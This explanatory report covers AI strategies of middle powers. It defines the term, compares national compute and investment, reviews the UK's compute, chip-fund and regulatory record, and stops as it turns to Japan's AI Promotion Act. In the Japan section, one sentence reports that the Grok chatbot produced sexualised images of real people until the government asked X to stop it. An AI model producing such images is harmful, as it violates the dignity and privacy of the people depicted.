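# AI strategies of middle powers such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada

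## Which countries are AI middle powers, and how far are they from the frontier?

An AI middle power is an advanced state with real industrial, scientific or market weight that hosts no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada are the usual examples, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, Australia, Israel and Singapore also qualify. These places have good universities and large companies, and several of them make things that are essential to AI production, but frontier models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, calls this a significant conundrum for the rest of the world. Governments outside the two leaders have to decide how much AI to build at home,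 how much to buy and from whom, and what to offer in return, whether chips, sites and electricity for data centres, or expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities.

A government's starting position partly determines whether any of those offers gives it a say in how companies build frontier models. That position is harder to establish than the short definition suggests, and the first difficulty is the term "AI middle power" itself.

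### A label from diplomacy

In the sixteenth century, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero sorted states into great, middle and small (Patrick, 2026, *The Middle Power Moment*). He considered a middle state strong enough to stand without help from others. The modern usage dates from the 1940s, when Canadian and Australian officials wanted their countries to have a recognised place in the new United Nations. They failed to win special representation on the Security Council. But according to *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023), scholars embraced the identity that the campaign had created, and they have argued about its meaning ever since.

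Robertson and Carr distinguish four kinds of definition. A functional definition looks at the role a state plays in international institutions, a hierarchical one ranks states by population, economic output or military spending, a behavioural one looks for a habit of multilateral diplomacy, and an identity definition relies on how a government describes itself. All four have problems. Canada and Australia, the standard examples, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth in the world by economic size or military capacity, far from the middle of 195 states. *Rethinking ‘middle powers’ as a category of practice* (de Bhal, 2023) criticises one ranking scheme that puts Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India among the great powers and starts the middle tier at roughly tenth place, so that two states one place apart can count as different kinds of state. The behavioural definition doesn't distinguish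 middle powers from other states, since almost every government works through multilateral bodies. Self-description is also disputed, and one historian of Canadian foreign policy calls Canada's middle-power identity a myth.

De Bhal proposes asking how governments use the phrase "middle power" instead of which countries qualify. He argues that it lets states with no prospect of becoming great powers distinguish themselves from small ones. Robertson and Carr go further and would leave the concept to historians. But on 20 January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the fiction of a rules-based order under American hegemony had collapsed, and called on middle powers to unite. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) credits that speech with turning a descriptive label into a political doctrine.

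So the term "middle power" carries status, and governments accept or refuse it for reasons unrelated to technology. Patrick expects that India, France and the United Kingdom, among others, might resist it. A definition of AI middle powers needs a test that does not depend on how a country sees itself.

### Two definitions for AI

In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Anton Leicht applies the term to most advanced economies other than the United States and China, including Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. In his account, they all need to find a niche to share in AI-driven growth, and they depend on defensive tools owned by others for protection against AI-powered attacks. He sets no threshold for "advanced", but his inclusion of India suggests he means total economic and technical weight more than income per head. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay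 Neutral?* gives a similar list that includes Canada, but describes the group as economies that are leaving their options open. Under a strict reading of that description, a country would no longer qualify once it committed to one side.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model when it is created, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The survey found little binding law on model developers. Its definition deliberately leaves out economic advancement. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several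 members of the G7 group of large, rich democracies.

Under their test, a jurisdiction has no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there had, according to published outside estimates, trained a general-purpose model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. That is the frontier threshold in California's Senate Bill 53.

Schwab and colleagues name two boundary cases, France and Canada. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold on estimated compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing power grows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which examined 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. At that rate, the machines become ten times as powerful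 in about two and a half years, and a training run that was once at the frontier becomes routine. Mistral could cross the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold while trailing the leaders by as much as before, and France would then no longer count as a middle power, even though it still depended just as much on American chips. A definition tied to the best current models avoids this problem but makes the boundary vaguer.

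The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier models, has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of the criterion would exclude Britain. Schwab and colleagues still include it in their sample, which makes sense if the developer is considered to be Google, which Chatham House notes bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activity by firms headquartered in a country and activity on its soil under foreign ownership. A government's options differ in the two cases, and neither gives it control. British ministers can legislate for DeepMind's London office, but the parent company in California can decide which models to train and where. Britain therefore has more to work with than most middle powers, and it is a poor fit for Schwab and colleagues' description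 of states that govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

The two definitions treat the United Arab Emirates differently. Schwab and colleagues include it, but its status under Leicht's wording is open because lists differ on whether this rich country is an "advanced economy". Its large data-centre project, Stargate UAE, illustrates the position of a middle power. The project involves a great deal of hardware, but it relies on partnerships with the US government, the American chip designer Nvidia and the American developer OpenAI, under terms that the UAE does not set.

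India is a middle power in AI because no Indian developer has trained a model at the frontier and it therefore has to obtain frontier models from abroad, as Japan does. Its status in diplomacy is disputed, but that matters little for AI. The ranking scheme that de Bhal criticises classes India as a great power, Patrick reports that India regards itself as an inevitable one, and two scholars whom Robertson and Carr discuss place it among the "awkward powers".

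The most workable definition covers states that have no frontier developer, as in Schwab and colleagues, but do have something substantial to trade, as Leicht requires. This excludes Kenya and Nigeria, however ambitious their draft laws are. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) instead use the term "AI bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for mid-sized economies that could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their resources. That definition relies on the disputed claim that pooling would be enough.

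### The AI stack, and why training favours giants

AI depends on a stack of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications, and on the people and data each layer needs. Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements. No country has them all. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes an earlier Brookings report that calls sovereignty over the full stack structurally infeasible for almost any country, because there are chokepoints throughout. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that they can halt everyone who depends on it.

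"Sovereign AI", the ability to develop, run or control AI without another state's permission, only makes sense when each layer of the technology is considered separately, since a country may own its data centres and still import every chip in them. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that attempting complete self-reliance can backfire by turning ordinary trade into a weapon, and warns against treating every dependence as a vulnerability to eliminate.

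At the model layer, costs come from training and inference. Training creates a model, and the developer pays its large cost once per model, however many people later use it. Inference is the running of the finished model, and its cost grows with use. The central argument of Abecassis and colleagues is that inference costs are spread across countries roughly in line with the number of users, whereas a training run costs the same whether the model serves Canada or the whole world. They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion over the same two years. A frontier programme also needs continuous research and a succession of models, so it costs more than a single training run. They conclude that no single bridge power could sustain such a programme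 on domestic compute without something like a war economy.

Leicht starts from much the same facts but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that middle powers should stay out of a race they cannot win, buy enough compute to run crucial AI services on their own soil, and invest in industries that AI makes more valuable. The two positions differ on whether several governments can act as one large buyer for long enough to matter, but neither suggests that a country could succeed alone. Leicht also notes that inference may cost more than some hope, because developers increasingly get better results by having models compute for longer when they answer. Even a free, downloadable model may therefore need a lot of infrastructure to run well.

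### Compute, investment and models by country

The standard unit of compute is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18 per cent or so. The estimate is dated 27 October 2026 and based on customs records. The American share was higher, at 78 per cent, for compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), who reported on the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成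 加速拉大與中國差距*.

Older estimates agree on the United States but disagree about China, mainly because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* added up the performance of known machines by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* tracks sales of leading chips by buyer, regardless of where the chips are installed, and omits chips smuggled into China.

| Measure | Coverage and date | United States | China |
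|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of AI compute (Epoch AI) | Customs and production data since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of AI supercomputers by location (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 500 machines, 2019 to early 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of leading AI chips (Epoch AI for the American companies, Epoch AI for China) | Cumulative, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |

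Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch's data on computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. None of these corrections would move a middle power up the list.

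The most direct comparison for the middle powers is a chart by Abecassis and colleagues for October 2025. It shows 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined (Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada), an American lead over the six of nearly fourteen to one. The chart covers only a fraction of the world's chips, which Stanford puts at 17.1 million, so the ratio is more useful than the totals. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in May 2025 that they had become marginal in AI clusters, largely because technology companies, most of them American, now own the kind of large machines that governments and universities once ran.

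That change of ownership also complicates any count by territory. Five hyperscalers (very large cloud companies), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They build all over the world, so a new data centre in a middle power may add to the national total but still be American-owned. Just over 60 of the world's largest sites, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 per cent of deployed compute, and only three of them are in China, according to Epoch's July 2026 data (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

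Private investment is at least as concentrated. Private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited by Brookings. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true gap is smaller than 23-fold. Chatham House puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. In March 2025, the hardware in a single American system, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was worth $7 billion, more than private investors put into the whole British AI sector in 2024.

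Middle powers look closer to the frontier when measured by number of models. According to the South Korean science ministry's tally of Epoch AI's list of notable models, reported by Brookings, American developers produced 59 in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, with four more Korean models added from the first half of 2026. Eight is a remarkable number for a country of South Korea's size. But a notable model is not necessarily a frontier one, and Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese systems. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, weights models by training compute. On that measure, the United States and China account for nearly everything at the frontier.

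### How national rankings work, and what they leave out

An index of national AI strength ranks countries by converting a selection of numbers like these to a common scale, weighting each one and adding up the results. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a companion to the AI Index, lets users change the weights and switch between totals and figures per head. The Global AI Index from the British news company Tortoise scores countries on both the absolute scale of their AI activity and its intensity relative to population or economy. In April 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added a Sovereign AI Index, a sign of how far interest had moved from AI activity to control of AI.

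The choices matter a great deal, as the notable-model counts show. China has 35 models and South Korea has eight. But South Korea, with about 52 million people, has 1.5 models for every ten million, while China, with about 1.4 billion, has 0.25. South Korea's rate is about six times China's and close to the 1.7 of the United States, which has some 340 million people.

Now build a small index from both measures, with the American value set to 1 in each. China scores 0.59 on totals and 0.14 per head; South Korea scores 0.14 and 0.89. If *w* is the weight on the per-head measure, the combined scores are:

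- China: 0.59(1 − *w*) + 0.14*w*
- South Korea: 0.14(1 − *w*) + 0.89*w*

China's and South Korea's scores are equal when *w*, the weight on population-adjusted output, is about 0.38. China ranks second in the world at a weight of 30 per cent, and South Korea ranks second at 40 per cent, with no change in either country. The second ranking may be a fair measure of industrial vitality, but it is misleading as a measure of the ability to train a frontier model, because a training run needs the same total quantity of chips whatever the country's population.

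Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones. To check that their twenty jurisdictions covered a meaningful range, Schwab and colleagues scored them on six equally weighted clusters: economic weight, defence, resources and compute, diplomatic agility, democracy and AI-governance infrastructure, and participation in international AI governance. France scored highest, with 8.15, and Kenya lowest, with 3.42. Compute is only half of one cluster, so the score reflects general standing in AI diplomacy and is a poor measure of distance from the frontier. It is harmless as a check on the sample's range but would be an odd ranking of AI power.

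Some rankings rest on unreliable data. *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, credits the United States with 39.7 million H100 equivalents. That is more than twice the world total in Stanford's later report, probably because the ranking mixes planned sites with working ones. In the charting site Voronoi's version, the United Arab Emirates comes second with more than 23 million equivalents from around 188,000 chips, which would make each chip equivalent to about 120 H100s. China is second by number of chips, with more than 628,000, but ranks behind India in H100 equivalents. Anyone who cites such a table as evidence that a government's strategy has succeeded may be citing capacity that has only been announced.

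Even with perfect data, an index adds scores together, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, whereas a supply chain produces nothing if one necessary input is missing. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but also notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A ranking by data centres would put Taiwan far down the list, although the American centres could not expand without it. They also depend on the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips, and on South Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors.

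A company's headquarters and factories may also be in different countries. Liu and Turobov link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one of them on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign companies. A ranking that counts only headquarters or only territory will overrate one of these countries and underrate the other, and it will not show whether either government could stop a shipment.

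### From research plans to the question of control

Middle powers' aims for AI have changed about as quickly as the technology. In the first phase, from 2017, governments treated AI as a field of science to fund and an ethical matter to consider ahead of time. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017 set the pattern by funding research institutes and a programme on AI's social and legal implications. International texts from those years covered AI systems in general and, as Schwab and colleagues observe, distinguished between them only by application, if at all. There was little reason then to single out a few very large models from a few companies.

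OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted governments to make safety central to AI policy. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process of 2023 covered "the most advanced AI systems", and Schwab and colleagues identify it as the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability. Some governments also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. This agenda appealed to middle powers because it offered them a role alongside frontier developers at a price they could afford.

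By 2025 the emphasis had shifted to infrastructure and growth, and planned spending was much higher. The European Union's InvestAI programme, announced in February 2025, aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for AI. The tender, issued on 30 July 2026, offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites, and the EU hoped to attract at least twice that from private investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026, and notes that the public commitment had shrunk over eighteen months. Plans on this scale can still supply local users and researchers, but they do not bring middle powers much closer to the frontier.

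The 2026 phase starts from those figures and Carney's speech. Chatham House's February paper is typical. It treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and recommends four ways to gain more control within it: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published three days earlier, puts less weight on control. Leicht and Ball argue that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own economies and governments. Their advice assumes that the models will stay on sale, which looked less certain after June 2026, when a US export directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users until the US government lifted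 the controls.

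## What has the United Kingdom's AI strategy set out to do, and what has it delivered?

Like other middle powers, Britain first concentrated on funding AI research and later began to worry about control. In September 2021 Boris Johnson's Conservative government published a ten-year National AI Strategy. Ministers assumed that Britain was already one of the strongest countries in AI research, and they wanted to keep that position and spread its benefits. They planned to invest in skills, data and computing, help companies in every sector and region adopt AI, and regulate it well. ChatGPT's release was still more than a year away, and dependence on a few foreign models was not yet a political issue.

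In January 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government accepted all 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which it had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. Clifford thought Britain had excellent researchers and a lively start-up scene but risked buying everything important from abroad. He wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with serious companies at several layers of the AI stack. His recommendations covered infrastructure, the use of AI in public services and business, and support for home-grown developers. Most of what ministers have done since puts some part of the plan into practice, although their emphasis has moved steadily towards security and hardware.

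### Public compute

The first instrument is a set of publicly funded supercomputers. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *UK Compute Roadmap*, which described the existing public machines as fragmented and routinely oversubscribed. Most were due to reach the end of their working lives within 18 months. DSIT promised up to £2 billion by 2030. Over £1 billion of this was to expand the AI Research Resource, a network of AI supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use free of charge, and up to £750 million was for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027. The Edinburgh machine partly restored an £800 million Conservative plan that Labour had cancelled in August 2024.

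Some computing time on the AI Research Resource is open to general applicants, and some goes to scientific priorities that the government chooses. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, each have a guaranteed share.

DSIT aims to raise the network's capacity from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 in 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, and "AI" means that the calculations use low-precision arithmetic, which is suitable for AI models. Nvidia rates an H100 chip at just under 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second on the most generous version of this measure. Capacity would therefore grow from about 5,300 H100 equivalents to about 106,000, which is 0.6 per cent of Stanford's world total for 2026.

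Britain's share will probably be much smaller by 2030, because a twentyfold rise over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for the world total. DSIT forecast that demand for compute at the frontier would grow 10,000-fold by 2030. The expanded network could support a lot of science and model testing, but it would not sustain a frontier developer, especially with so many users sharing it.

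Progress so far is modest. The government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), presents the launch of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol as a first step towards the twentyfold expansion. But the Conservatives had commissioned Isambard-AI in 2023, and its 21 exaFLOPS are the baseline from which DSIT measures that expansion. An unofficial map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, puts the published total at 22 exaFLOPS by adding one from Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. Ministers promised to expand Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by spring 2026, and the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) lists a new machine there called Zenith. If "sixfold" refers to Dawn's one exaFLOPS, the total would be about 27, or 6 per cent of the target. The budget is weighted towards the later years, and annual investment is due to pass £300 million only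 in 2029. The industry body techUK welcomed the roadmap but complained that it lacked detail on how to bring together Britain's scattered talent, infrastructure and technology.

### AI Growth Zones

DSIT expects public machines to provide only a small share of Britain's compute. For the rest it relies on AI Growth Zones, sites where the government makes it easier for private companies to build very large data centres. The companies pay for the buildings and chips, while the state offers planning reforms, better access to the grid and, in Scotland and north-east England, cheaper power. Each zone also receives £5 million to encourage local use of AI, and a central delivery unit brokers deals over power, planning permission and the sale of computing capacity.

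Britain aims to have at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its 2025 capacity. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) DSIT wants each zone to be able to supply at least 500 megawatts by then, and at least one to exceed a gigawatt.

By January 2026 ministers had designated five zones, two of them in Wales and one in Scotland. The UK government credits them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but these figures are what companies have pledged. The progress report doesn't give the megawatts in operation or chips installed at any zone, and describes the move "from designation to delivery" as still to come. Even if all five zones reached DSIT's minimum sizes by 2030, they would add about 3 gigawatts to the existing 2, so meeting the 6-gigawatt goal would require more zones or building elsewhere.

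DSIT also argues that the zones will end Britain's reliance on overseas providers, but projects such as OpenAI's Stargate UK depend on a foreign developer's plans.

### The Sovereign AI Unit and its fund

Clifford proposed the Sovereign AI Unit to address the shortage of large British AI companies. In its first year it mostly gave grants and computing time, including £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium assembling data on how drug molecules attach to proteins. It also pursued partnerships with the American developer Anthropic and Canada's Cohere. In April 2026 the unit launched a venture capital fund of up to £500 million, with James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital as chair.

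The fund buys small stakes in young companies on commercial terms. Sovereign AI advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million. It also offers fast-track visas, government contracts and up to one million GPU hours on public supercomputers, none of which a private investor can provide. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour, so the maximum grant is equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year. That is plenty for training a specialised model or testing a new research idea, but a tiny fraction of the computing time needed for a frontier training run.

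One of the unit's first two investments was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure. Tech Monitor named six more start-ups that received supercomputer time: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In August, the chip designer OLIX became the fifth equity investment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The fund's *Portfolio Careers* page also lists Cusp AI, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic Labs is an odd choice for a sovereign fund because Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded it to develop drugs with DeepMind's technology.

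In November the fund added Fractile, another chip designer, and Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI. Fractile raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The fund keeps individual sums confidential, according to DSIT's announcement about Ineffable, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. If it put £10 million into Fractile, the top of its usual range, it supplied less than 2 per cent of the round and owns about 0.2 per cent of the company. Seven stakes of that size would have used £70 million of the fund's £500 million.

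Wise defended these small investments in *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), telling Tech.eu that they could change a company's course even while American AI firms were raising billions. He has a point about companies at their first or second funding round, where a few million pounds and a supercomputer allocation may decide whether a project happens. His argument is less convincing for Fractile, which had large private backers, and such a small stake would give the state little control over a company that later wanted to sell or move abroad.

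### The AI Hardware Plan and advance purchases

In their June 2026 hardware plan, ministers worry that a few foreign suppliers control chip technology and that other countries turn British inventions into businesses. They intend to concentrate on what British firms already do well, namely chip design, secure hardware and photonics (the use of light to carry or process data), rather than reproduce the whole supply chain.

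The headline figure was "over £1.1 billion" of public and private investment. It consists of:

- £750 million for a new AI supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a hardware fund run by the American investor Playground Global
- £120 million for research and prototypes
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for hardware security

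The supercomputer therefore accounts for two-thirds of the plan's funding. It will belong to the AI Research Resource, for which DSIT had already promised over £1 billion in 2025, so adding the two headline figures may count some of the money twice. The new supercomputer is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which also costs £750 million.

The supercomputer's budget includes £400 million for specialised chips. Of that, £150 million is an advance market commitment, in which a government agrees to buy a product before it is ready for the market. A young chip company has to show customers that its hardware works at scale and show investors that it has customers. A signed government order helps with both, but the government accepts the risk that the product arrives late or performs badly.

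The plan said ministers would award the money "this summer". The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the contracts on 6 December, in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Fractile, OLIX and Lumai share £146.8 million. The state is now both a shareholder in Fractile and OLIX and a customer of theirs. This is coherent industrial policy, but it makes the orders weaker evidence of what an independent buyer would think of the chips.

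All three companies are working on chips for inference, which is a sensible niche. These chips may be Britain's best chance of influencing frontier developers, who would want cheaper chips wherever they came from. That influence would depend on the chips working at scale and on foreign factories making the most advanced ones.

On 8 December the government claimed to have "delivered" more than £300 million under the plan in six months (Cabinet Office, *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain*, 2026). Its list includes the new chip contracts, a £48 million commitment to skills and £35 million in research funding calls. Much of this is money promised or contracted rather than working hardware, which is normal after six months.

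### A new government and its first Budget

In March 2026, Rachel Reeves, Starmer's chancellor, announced a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum technologies and an aim to achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7 (Public Sector Executive, *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK's position as AI world leader*). By late July, Starmer and Reeves had left office. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT in his first week and divided its work among other departments.

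According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce would lead overall strategy. The enlarged business department took on science and emerging industries, and the culture department took on the Government Digital Service. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend cabinet.

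In theory, the reorganisation brings AI closer to the prime minister. But James Ball, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), warned that Burnham might have spread responsibility for AI so thinly that nobody could take charge of it, and said it was unclear how much of the work Narayan would oversee. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. The reorganisation may partly explain why the chip contracts missed their summer date.

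The instruments themselves survived. In August the new chancellor, John Healey, launched a *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, and on 24 October he set out his wider plans in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The main sums were:

| Measure | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
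| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Model testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for British firms |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | More investment in British companies |
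| Work on AI and jobs | £10 million a year | Understanding and preparing for changes in employment |

The Budget on 28 October included more than £700 million for AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*. More than half of that is for protection against biological, cyber and AI-related threats, a clear change from the growth agenda of January 2025. Two days before the Budget, Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reported a figure of £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, but in November the Cabinet Office said in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) that Healey had given the fund an additional £140 million. Either the Budget was more generous than the preview or the two figures cover different things.

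Healey presented the package as a way to reduce dependence on other countries. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on it. That is a good bargain for British science, but it also means a national security laboratory will rely on American models from the start.

### How much of the plan has the government delivered?

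By its own assessment, the government had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions by January 2026. That count gives every action the same weight, whether it involves publishing guidelines for public datasets or expanding the country's computing capacity. In a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament about how to measure its progress, the government listed indicators such as the share of civil servants in digital roles and the extent of responsible AI adoption. These are reasonable tests of a modern public service, but they would not show whether Britain was becoming an AI maker.

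The strategy's clearest results are in adoption. The UK government reports that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans, and that companies have delivered a million free AI courses. Smaller tools are at an earlier stage. For example, Minute, which takes notes of official meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. None of this needed a British frontier model, which supports Leicht and Ball's case for competing on the use of AI, although the number of scans does not show whether patients did better.

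Britain is not spending enough to make frontier AI. The five American companies in Brookings's comparison may spend an average of about $140 billion each in 2026. At that rate, one of them would take about a week to match Britain's £2 billion public compute programme, which runs to 2030, and under three days to match Healey's whole AI package. More careful delivery would not close a gap of that size. The British sums make sense as bets on particular niches and as spending that a competent state needs, and it is fairer to judge them on those terms than by the ambition in ministers' forewords.

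### The frontier AI bill

Binding regulation would have been the most direct attempt to affect how companies build frontier models, and it would have cost very little. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its planned laws, the new government said it would seek to legislate.

Eighteen months later the government had still not introduced a bill, and its progress report on the Action Plan did not mention one. The report's section on safe and trusted AI covers model testing, money for regulators and support for companies that check AI products. Its most prominent regulatory proposal, the AI Growth Lab, would loosen regulation by allowing supervised trials of products that current rules hold back. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, described the government's approach as pragmatic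 and free of unnecessary red tape in a speech at Bloomberg the same month. Healey's security measures in October were all spending commitments and placed no new duties on developers. The AI Security Institute had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, but only with the developers' consent, because it had no legal power to require testing.

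## How does Japan plan to use AI to revive its industry?

Japan's government acknowledges in its AI policy that the country lags behind in AI. In the communications ministry's survey for fiscal 2024, 26.7 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China. About 55 per cent of Japanese companies used it at work, compared with more than 90 per cent in both other countries. Japan's workforce is also shrinking. The country had 75 million people of working age in 2020, and the government's demographers expect 62 million in 2040.

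The third problem is the "digital deficit". In 2024 Japan spent about ¥6.7 trillion ($44 billion) more on foreign cloud computing, software, online advertising and similar services than it earned from selling them abroad. NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial technology, summarises Japan's main model-building project in *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. The summary warns that the deficit could widen, and supply could become insecure, if Japanese developers keep building on foreign AI models.

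### A law to promote AI

The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mostly gives duties to the government. Ministers must draw up a basic plan, support research, provide shared computing and data, and train people. Companies must cooperate with these measures, but the Act contains no penalties. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked the social network X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people.

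The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister attends. Prime minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to raise the share of the population using generative AI to 50 per cent and later to 80 per cent, and to attract about ¥1 trillion of private investment.

Ministers chose to promote AI because they thought Japan's main problem was too little of it. A government study group concluded in early 2025 that existing laws could deal with most harms. The public was more cautious. In a survey the group cited, 77 per cent of Japanese respondents wanted AI regulation and only 13 per cent thought current rules were adequate. The Act is partly an attempt to reassure the public without driving developers away. It also fits Japan's preference for voluntary international rules, such as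 the G7's Hiroshima Process.

Japan's copyright law had already made the country attractive to AI developers. Since 2019, article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, copy published works to train a model without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Newspaper publishers want stronger protection. The exception helps American developers as much as Japanese ones, and it does not give developers access to the factory records that Japan's main project depends on, which companies keep secret.

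### Noetra and the FRONTia project

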